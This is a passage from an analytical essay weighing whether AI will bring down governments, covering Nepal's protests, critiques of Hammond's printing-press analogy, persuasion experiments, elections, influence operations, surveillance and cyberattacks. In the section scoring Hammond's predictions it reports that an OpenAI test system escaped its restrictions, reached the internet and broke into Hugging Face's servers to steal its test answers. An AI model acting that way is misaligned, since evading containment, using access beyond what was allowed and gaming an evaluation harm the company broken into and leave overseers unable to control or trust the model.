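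After Oli resigned, the army took control of the streets and asked the protesters to suggest an interim leader. Activists debated the choice on Discord, a chat platform, in a group with more than 100,000 members. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won roughly half of the approximately 7,700 votes in an online poll. Nobody could check whether the voters were Nepali or had voted twice. On 12 September the president appointed Karki, dissolved the lower house of parliament, and scheduled an election for March 2026.

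This was an irregular change of government. The constitution requires prime ministers to come from the lower house, and Karki was not a member. But the constitution stayed in force and the presidency survived, so it was not clearly a regime breakdown. Nepal had already had more than a dozen governments since it abolished the monarchy in 2008. Nepalis had also forced greater changes without social media. Mass protests ended the ban on political parties in 1990, and in 2006, when only about one Nepali in a hundred used the internet, they ended the king's direct rule.

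### What the platforms caused and what they carried

In Nepal, TikTok videos may have made people angrier about unemployment and corruption, much as 3G made corruption scandals more damaging elsewhere, but the platforms did not create either problem. The government's decision to ban the platforms probably affected the timing of the revolt by giving people with different complaints a common one. By the second day, the police had killed so many people that protesters had a much stronger reason to be on the streets, and lifting the ban did not calm them.

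Discord had a limited role in choosing Karki. Without it, the activists would have had more trouble agreeing on a name and might have chosen somebody else. But the vote mattered only because the army was willing to listen. A study of Egypt also suggests that messages matter through the crowds they help to assemble. Enikolopov and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that Twitter activity rose before protests in Tahrir Square. Companies connected to the powerful had lower returns after the protests, but the tweets had no separate effect on those companies.

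Young people in Morocco and Madagascar also organized on Discord within weeks of Oli's fall, with very different results. In Morocco, they demanded better hospitals and schools, the government promised more spending, and the monarchy was never in serious danger. In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts continued until an elite army unit changed sides in October. The president fled, and the unit's colonel took power.

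## The argument from the printing press to AI

Social media had different effects in Egypt, Russia and Nepal, but many forecasts about AI rest on a single, much older case, the printing press. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this argument in the third part of his 2023 essay for the foundation on AI and the state. He says his "null hypothesis" is that widely available AI will be "at least as destabilizing as the printing press." A null hypothesis is the assumption a researcher keeps until the evidence counts strongly against it, usually that there is no effect. Hammond instead assumes a large effect, which puts the burden of proof on skeptics.

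His reasoning has three premises:

1. Printing led to civil wars and uprisings, and eventually to the modern nation-state.
2. Other great technological transitions also brought regime change. Hammond's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which a blog reposted in 2025, lists the agricultural revolution, printing and industrialization.
3. Institutions depend on what it costs people to bargain, to find information, and to monitor and enforce agreements. The internet changed these costs somewhat, and AI will change them dramatically.

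In *The Narrow Path*, a later Center for Humane Technology interview, he says we should by default expect institutional changes "of similar magnitude" to those that followed earlier technologies, but in much less time.

### Cheaper bargaining and monitoring

The premise about costs comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist because hiring an outsider for every task is expensive. Someone has to find the outsider, agree on terms and check the work. Hammond applies this to governments in the second part of his Foundation for American Innovation essay. In principle, a factory could negotiate with everyone who breathes its smoke, but in practice it is cheaper for the state to tax pollution. If AI agents made such negotiations cheap, people might need the state for fewer things.

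Hammond's best evidence that communication costs shape governments is a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the United States between 1817 and 1905. Railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which let them see what happened when politicians could watch distant officials more closely. They found that easier monitoring helped the federal bureaucracy grow. So the premise has some support, but in this case the technology made the state stronger.

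Hammond uses the term "regime change" loosely. In another of his examples, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years as Uber and Lyft expanded, and the companies' rating systems took over much of the work of a public commission. He calls this a "microcosmic regime change." If changes like this count, AI will almost certainly cause regime change, but every constitution in the world could survive it. The claim that AI will bring down governments needs much more evidence.

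### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways AI could ruin a free country. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly balanced in power. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan," and one that becomes too weak to keep order or protect rights is an "absent Leviathan." The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly favor one side.

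Bullock and colleagues focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. A government could use AGI to watch everyone, but private groups could use it to overwhelm the government. For example, Hammond expects AI lawyers to flood the courts with so many lawsuits that people turn to private arbitrators.

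Hammond thinks AI will, on balance, weaken the state in liberal democracies, because companies adopt it faster than governments and constitutions limit what officials may do with it. He imagines an almost perfect lie detector. American police could not force a suspect to take the test, because the Constitution protects people from forced self-incrimination, but an employer could secretly run it on a video of a job applicant.

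The corridor is a useful guide to what might go wrong, but it makes Hammond's forecast hard to refute, because either a stronger or a weaker state would fit it. He expects countries to fall into three groups by the 2040s: police states and Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and high-tech open societies. It is hard to think of a country that could not be put into one of them.

A better test would measure how close each country is to the edge of the corridor and how far AI pushes it. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) attempts the first step by using language models to score the power of state and society in various countries over time. The United States and Britain end up inside the corridor, while China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave it as the state becomes dominant. These results largely match Acemoglu and Robinson's own classification, but the models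 may have learned it from their book or from reviews. The paper also describes Congolese state power as rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not become president until 1965. We can't yet use scores like these to estimate how big a push a country could withstand.

Hammond makes one prediction that could clearly fail. He says the American government of 2040 will look as different to us as the government of the 1940s would have looked to people before industrialization. A fair test of his broader claim would be whether regimes break down more often in the decades after AI becomes widespread than they did before. If they do not, he would have to explain why or give up the claim.

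### How Hammond chose his precedents

The claim that printing caused upheaval is partly right. Early presses probably made German cities more likely to turn Protestant in the first decades of the Reformation. But the Hussites revolted without printing, and in England the surge of pamphlets mostly followed the collapse of royal authority.

The claim that printing produced the nation-state is weaker. In Hammond's own account, European rulers consolidated their territories by building armies, professionalizing tax collection and threatening their neighbors. The Ottomans did all of this with almost no printing in Turkish, and listed their taxpayers in handwritten registers. Printing may have made these tasks easier, but a large and well-armed state could manage without it.

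Hammond uses three earlier transitions as his reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws an expectation. Only one of them, printing, is an information technology. Like the studies that Geddes criticized, his list leaves out technologies such as the telephone and the typewriter, which changed how offices and governments worked but which few people blame for revolutions.

The other two cases are not very similar to AI either. People began farming more than five thousand years before the first states appeared, so there were no regimes for agriculture to overthrow. Britain industrialized first and kept its monarchy and Parliament throughout. It extended the vote, which can count as a regime breakdown under Djuve and colleagues' definition but is hardly what Hammond means by "destabilizing." France overthrew its monarchy in 1792, before it had much modern industry.

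Hammond also cites the stirrup as a small invention with large social effects, but that story has not held up.

Almost any country will have a regime breakdown during a long enough transition. If 2 percent of regimes break down each year, a country has about an 87 percent chance of at least one breakdown in a century. Industrialization and the spread of printing both took more than a century in most of the world.

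Other writers have chosen different precedents. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, considers an unlikely but disastrous future in which AGI concentrates the economy and destroys democratic institutions. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to Indigenous societies. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that many disputes about AI's future are really philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change. The choice of precedents supports their view, because two people who agree about what AI will be able to do could still expect different outcomes, such as civil war or conquest, if they reason from different precedents.

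### How much an upheaval tells us

Even if Hammond had chosen his cases well, finding an upheaval after each technology would be weak evidence that the technology caused it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that printing makes political upheaval more likely. Suppose also that a major upheaval within a century is 90 percent likely if printing matters and 80 percent likely if it does not, because Europeans had plenty of other things to fight about. (These numbers are invented.) After seeing an upheaval, the person should believe that printing matters with probability

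(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

So a century of war and revolution should raise confidence in the claim only from 50 percent to 53 percent. A peaceful century would be much more informative, lowering it to 33 percent.

More cases would help a little. If three independent transitions were all followed by upheaval, and the same numbers applied to each, someone who saw a 50 percent chance that such transitions make upheaval more likely should raise it to about 59 percent. But this holds only if the researcher picked the transitions without knowing how they turned out. If Hammond picked them because upheaval followed, they should not change the belief, since he would have found upheaval in them whether or not such transitions make it more likely.

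A more precise prediction would be much stronger evidence if it came true. Suppose the theory predicted upheaval in a particular decade, when upheaval was 30 percent likely if printing mattered and 10 percent likely if it did not. An upheaval in that decade would raise confidence in the theory from 50 percent to 75 percent.

The same reasoning applies to AI. In *AGI and Political Unrest*, Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI policy, expects "a turbulent decade no matter what." If he is right, we will be able to infer very little about AI's effects from turbulence alone.

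### How long the effects might take

Luther's protest came 67 years after Gutenberg developed his press, and the English Civil War came about 190 years after it. If AI followed the same schedule from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the equivalent of the Reformation would come around 2090 and the equivalent of the civil war after 2210. Hammond expects American institutions to begin breaking down in the early 2030s.

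The history of printing does not support his assumption that AI will work faster, though he may be right, since companies can deliver software to millions of people overnight. Bullock and colleagues themselves describe how slowly organizations can respond to a working system. In one field evaluation, a tax department's software identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. Follow-up was still slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

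Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make delays like this central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow changes in how people and organizations work. Factories, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, which would give governments time to adapt.

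The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the one about slow adoption. The group expects developments two to ten years away to cause a profound jump in AI's capabilities. If so, the slow adoption of today's products is a poor guide to how quickly later ones will spread, because much more capable systems could do much of the adoption work themselves.

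This dispute creates a difficulty for Hammond, whose argument requires AI to resemble printing in its effects but not in its speed. If AI is a normal technology, printing may be a reasonable precedent, but the upheaval could be several generations away. If AI is as abnormal as the AI Futures Project believes, the upheaval could come soon, but then AI is so unlike a printing press that printing is weak evidence of its effects. AI could still have similar effects at a faster speed, but Hammond has to argue for the effects and the speed separately.

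### If the state no longer needs its people

A printing press copies what people have written, while an AI agent can also write the pamphlet, choose its readers, answer their objections and do their jobs. The comparison with printing could therefore understate how disruptive AI will be. It could also be wrong about the direction of the effect, because AI may help rulers more than rebels.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument of this kind without relying on printing. They start from the premise that governments need their citizens to pay taxes, obey orders as soldiers and police, and carry out policies as officials. Voting gives citizens some direct control over their government, but this dependence also protects them, even in a dictatorship, because soldiers can refuse to shoot.

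AI could remove this protection one step at a time, without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. Companies would replace workers because their competitors do, so a growing share of tax revenue would come from AI profits. Governments would automate their offices and armies because rival states do. Officials would then have less reason to educate people or listen to them. AI surveillance might also let a government detect unrest and stop it before it becomes effective.

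In this scenario, AI could make regimes last longer. Most people could lose any real influence even if elections continued and there was no civil war or revolution. A researcher who counted only regime breakdowns would miss this harm.

Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. Such governments can often buy the loyalty of elites and the army without taxing the population much, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the effect of new revenue depends heavily on a country's existing institutions. Oil states are also an imperfect comparison for AI because they still need human police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that no one has ever seen a state that did not depend on people, so their warning is hard to test or dismiss.

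In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi question whether AI would strengthen rulers. They compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated society to summaries that people can act on. Every summary leaves something out. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on the false figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to manipulate AI-written reports in much the same way. A dictator would also struggle to use AI to predict revolts, because repression stops people from openly expressing the discontent that the system would need to learn from.

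Farrell and Shalizi also reply to Bullock and colleagues, who suggest that a single vast AGI system might one day carry out the tasks of a bureaucracy. They object that officials must constantly choose between goals that have no common measure. During the Second World War, for example, the American agency in charge of production had to weigh the army's needs against those of civilians. A more capable machine could predict the results of each choice, but it could not show which was objectively right, so people would go on fighting over them.

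This point about conflicting goals should hold however good AI becomes, but their technical objections may not. They argue, for instance, that statistical models will always do worse on rare or new situations, but a future system could handle those situations less well than common ones and still handle them better than a human official. A ruler also does not need perfect information to put down a revolt, and cheap surveillance and machines that carry out orders might be enough.

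### Ferguson's nuclear parallel

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. He had compared the internet with the printing press in his 2017 book *The Square and the Tower*, so he does not reject the printing press as a precedent in general. With AI, he is concerned about the race between the United States and China. He likens the current American lead to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

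Ferguson's main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model within 6 to 18 months. He fears that China might act before the United States could exploit such a lead, perhaps by taking control of trade with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. He therefore wants the two countries to agree on arms control and companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

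Ferguson calls the nuclear analogy "admittedly imperfect." A bomb requires scarce material and large factories, while anyone with a copy of an AI model and enough ordinary computer hardware can run it. Nuclear weapons also stayed with states and did not start a wave of revolutions. If AI follows this precedent, the main danger to a regime is war with another country, whereas Hammond worries mostly about collapse from within. His remedy is for governments to adopt AI quickly and reform themselves, which could intensify the race Ferguson describes.

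Ferguson also considers the historian Matthew Lowenstein's comparison of people to horses, which is closer to gradual disempowerment. The number of horses on American farms fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974 because tractors and trucks replaced them. Unlike horses, people have votes, property and weapons to defend their position, at least for now, so the comparison is most useful as a warning about what could happen if they lost them.

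### Hammond's predictions for 2024 to 2027

Hammond deserves credit for publishing a timeline that others can check. The first period still has a year to run, but most of his predictions for it are specific enough to score provisionally as of December 2026:

| Prediction | What has happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Most internet content is synthetic | AI material is very common, but there is no agreed measure of its share | Unclear |
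| News media and Hollywood are the first to fight AI | Publishers and authors have sued AI companies, but the backlash is now much broader | Mostly right |
| Businesses automate routine office work, with an effect like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s | Many businesses use AI, but job losses are limited so far | Partly right |
| Several AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers | At least one AI system has escaped a test and broken into another company | Partly right |
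| Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications | Private companies still own most of the leading AI infrastructure | Wrong so far |
| Platforms shut out bots, and users move to private channels that verify they are human | Many sites restrict bots, but such verification is still uncommon | Partly right |
| Science starts to accelerate | It has in some fields, notably mathematics | Mostly right |

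Hammond also predicted that shared narratives would break down and that society would feel "infinitely less legible," but these claims are too vague to score.

The prediction about Hollywood was fairly easy, because film and television writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when Hammond published it in September 2023. He did not foresee how far opposition to AI would spread. Ferguson reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data center projects in 2025, worth $156 billion, and that about three quarters of Americans want more regulation of AI.

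The evidence on jobs is mixed. Ferguson cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, or by 16 percent after adjusting for other factors. Critics think higher interest rates explain some of the decline. Ferguson says the mass unemployment people fear has not yet happened.

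The prediction about leaked agents came closer to the truth than might have been expected in 2023. According to *The Thought*, a system that OpenAI was testing got around its restrictions, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to its test. But this was a single targeted break-in, whereas Hammond had compared his leaked agents to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988.

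On the whole, Hammond has been better at predicting what AI and companies would do than what governments would do. His one clear error was predicting a rush to nationalize. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but at home it has left AI largely to private companies, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review.

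None of Hammond's predictions for 2024 to 2027 involves a regime breakdown. In his timeline, regulators begin to lose control between 2032 and 2035, and strong states conquer failed ones only after 2040. Even if all the earlier predictions came true, they would show that he understands the technology but would provide very little evidence about whether it brings down governments.

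## What AI has done to politics so far

Nobody has shown that AI brought down a government in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Researchers have measured smaller outcomes, such as changes in opinion, spending on political ads and local protests. Most of these fall far short of regime breakdown, and one of the most careful studies suggests that AI can make an existing regime more secure.

### Persuasion in experiments

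A chatbot can affect politics most directly by changing what its users think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

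The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them:

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
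| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

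In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, and the canvassers and debaters no longer had a detectable effect. Neither AI nor people showed a lasting effect on donations when participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first.

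Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a political conversation that few chatbot users would choose to have. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups.

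For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, members of one of them each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95 percent range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale based on three questions, the covert argument had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

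The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. But rarity cannot explain the whole difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was roughly

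0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark is probably just less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast between 1 point and 21. Participants answered the final questions right after the open conversation, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the 21 points would shrink to about 3 within a year. Velez and colleagues found a somewhat larger covert effect among people whose chatbot had had a chance to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours. This fits the timing explanation, but those people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

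A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even this mild version made participants rate the chatbot as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

Both studies measured opinions about policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues also measured small donations. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, but the loser would still leave office under the usual rules. Persuasion would threaten a regime more directly if it convinced millions of people that an election had been stolen, or convinced soldiers to disobey orders, but neither study tested this.

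### Elections and fakes

Before the 2024 elections, officials and technology companies feared that convincing AI fakes would mislead voters. The American Prospect (2026) calls this an "AI apocalypse" that never came. A robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire to save their votes for November, but it had limited impact. Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone.

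Campaigns used AI far more in the American midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made ads on which campaigns had spent more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. These figures come from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reasons to make American elections look chaotic, but the count is Wesleyan's, and the group thinks it is too low. The figures don't measure whether the ads worked.

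James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. His victory is weak evidence for the general conclusion about the midterms in the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republicans lost up and down the ballot that year, so deepfakes could have lost him votes without changing the result. To find out whether they did, we would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

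Chatbots can also repeat fakes that others have made, and people may trust a chatbot's answer more than a stranger's post. The day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

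Few Americans were asking chatbots about the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of adults said they had used one for information about it. Most political questions that people ask chatbots are factual. Chatbots gave correct answers to questions about how, when and where to vote roughly 92 to 95 percent of the time, though less often in Spanish. If everyone in that 8 percent had asked one such question, about one American adult in 200 would have received a wrong answer. That could matter in a very close race, but nobody has measured how many people failed to vote because of a wrong answer.

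Experiments on persuading voters about candidates have had mixed results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points, perhaps because people there had weaker opinions of the candidates. Like Hackenburg and colleagues, Lin and colleagues arranged the conversations they studied, so the results do not show how many votes chatbots changed in the elections.

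In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) examined 112 false or misleading items that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. The other 46 could have contributed to harms ranging from online fraud to serious unrest. The study assessed what the items might do and did not measure whether anyone rioted because of them. The fact-checkers were certain of AI involvement in only 33 of the 112 cases.

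### Foreign influence campaigns

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also interfered in local politics. In May 2026, during protests against Bolivia's government, they released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

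This is the closest either campaign came to unrest, but the protests were already under way. The denial shows officials took the rumor seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone joined a protest because of it. OpenAI's ratings have the same limitation, since they reflect how far a message spread and who responded publicly, not how many people believed it.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but the operators' own social media comments attracted little attention, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

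It is also unclear how much AI added. OpenAI says the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier. The fake think tank's employees did much of its research themselves. Without AI, the Russians could probably have run a similar campaign at a higher cost. But OpenAI can report only what it catches on its own systems, so a campaign that used a freely downloadable model might never appear in its reports.

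### Jobs

Mass unemployment could destabilize a country more than propaganda could, but the American unemployment rate was only 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). But hiring had stalled, and employers had cut slightly more jobs than they added.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction connected with data centers has 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend implied.

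Companies' explanations are an unreliable guide to the true number. An executive cutting staff because sales are weak may tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Another may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people companies never hired, which is a serious gap if AI mainly affects young people looking for their first jobs.

Even with an accurate count, we would not know how people respond politically. The best evidence on that comes from research on industrial robots. In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that American districts with more exposure to robots shifted further toward Donald Trump in 2016. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not grown in the years before the election.

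Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many other factors could also have changed the result. The outcome was still a change of government under the existing rules.

No comparable study of language models seems to exist yet, and one may be harder to do. Ferguson cites the economist Steven Davis, who expects job losses from AI to be more geographically spread out than those caused by Chinese imports after 2001, and therefore less painful. Their spread would also make their effect on votes harder to detect by comparing districts.

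### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments were using AI to control their populations before chatbots became popular. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese government purchases with reports of unrest from the 2010s. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area.

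Because of this reverse causation, a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects the number of protests for reasons unrelated to policing. For example, people are less likely to demonstrate in heavy rain. They found that weather favorable to protest increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

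This is good evidence that something in those places discouraged protest, but it is less certain that facial recognition did. Although the weather is random, local governments chose how much of the technology to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have hired better-informed police or made more effective threats.

The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both the government and private customers. The economists suggest that this could reinforce itself, because unrest leads the state to buy technology that prevents unrest, and those purchases help the industry improve.

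*AI-tocracy* is the best available evidence that AI can stabilize a regime, but it measured local protests, not the regime's survival. Djuve and colleagues found that popular revolts account for only a small share of regime breakdowns, and coups for many more. Facial recognition might help a ruler watch disloyal generals, but it might also help the generals who control it. The study also covers an older and narrower kind of AI than today's language models, which can read messages as well as identify faces.

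Later work suggests that other governments also use AI this way. In *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (2023), the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest. A Reuters investigation the same year found that facial recognition cameras had helped Moscow's police arrest hundreds of protesters.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems, including one in China, one in Russia, license plate readers in the United States and facial recognition vans in Britain. It finds similar weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, such as police access to data collected for other purposes, and human reviewers who did not properly check the system's output. But it covers only systems used for surveillance, policing or controlling information, so it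 can't show how common these problems are in government AI generally. It also doesn't estimate whether any of the six made a government more secure.

### Cyberattacks

AI can also weaken a state by helping criminals or foreign governments attack its computers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but were not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

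Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate of reports had risen at least sevenfold. Many of these break-ins may have involved AI, but publicity about AI attacks could also have led organizations to look harder for intruders and report more break-ins.

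There is much less evidence that these attacks disrupted public services. In early October, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a city in Mississippi had shut down computer systems because of a ransomware attack (criminals lock up files and demand payment). It also reported that hackers had stolen information on more than 1.3 million people from Arizona's courts. Neither case clearly involved AI, and serious attacks on local governments were common before AI could help with them.

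Even a very damaging cyberattack can leave a regime intact. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the criminal group Conti disrupted tax collection and customs in Costa Rica and threatened to overthrow the government. The president declared a national emergency, but the country recovered and its constitution stayed in force. The attack might have been more dangerous in a country that was already at war or could not pay its soldiers.

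### The backlash against AI

People can also react politically to AI itself, whether or not its use has affected them. Ferguson observes that American society has turned against AI "before its effects have really been felt." He thinks this may be paranoia or foresight.

The backlash was clearest on 3 November 2026, when Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, most of which would restrict construction. Voters sided against the data centers in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

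Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These complaints would be just as strong if the data centers were processing bank records, so the votes are better evidence about the effects of building AI than about the effects of using it. Some people probably also voted out of a general dislike of AI, but the results of a zoning vote don't distinguish between these motives.

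Foreign governments may try to exploit this anger. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to produce comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. OpenAI needs many more data centers, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign. But it describes the debate as legitimate. Americans were already worried about their bills.

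So far, most of the backlash against AI has gone through existing institutions. Ferguson reports that American state legislators introduced about 370 AI-related measures in 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. Passing a law or voting down a building project is a sign that the political order is working.

According to Ferguson, activists opposed to AI have also used violence, throwing Molotov cocktails and firing bullets at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. These were serious crimes, but they targeted a businessman and were far from the organized fighting that has brought down governments. Anger at AI would be more dangerous to a regime if people of all parties came to believe that no election could change how the government dealt with AI. Ferguson instead expects ordinary party conflict, with Democrats accusing Republicans of serving technology companies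 if AI raises prices or destroys jobs.

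## How to tell AI's effects from other causes of unrest

Many governments were in trouble before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the causes remain. If another government falls, people who blame AI will have to show that those causes would not have brought it down anyway.

### What was already going wrong

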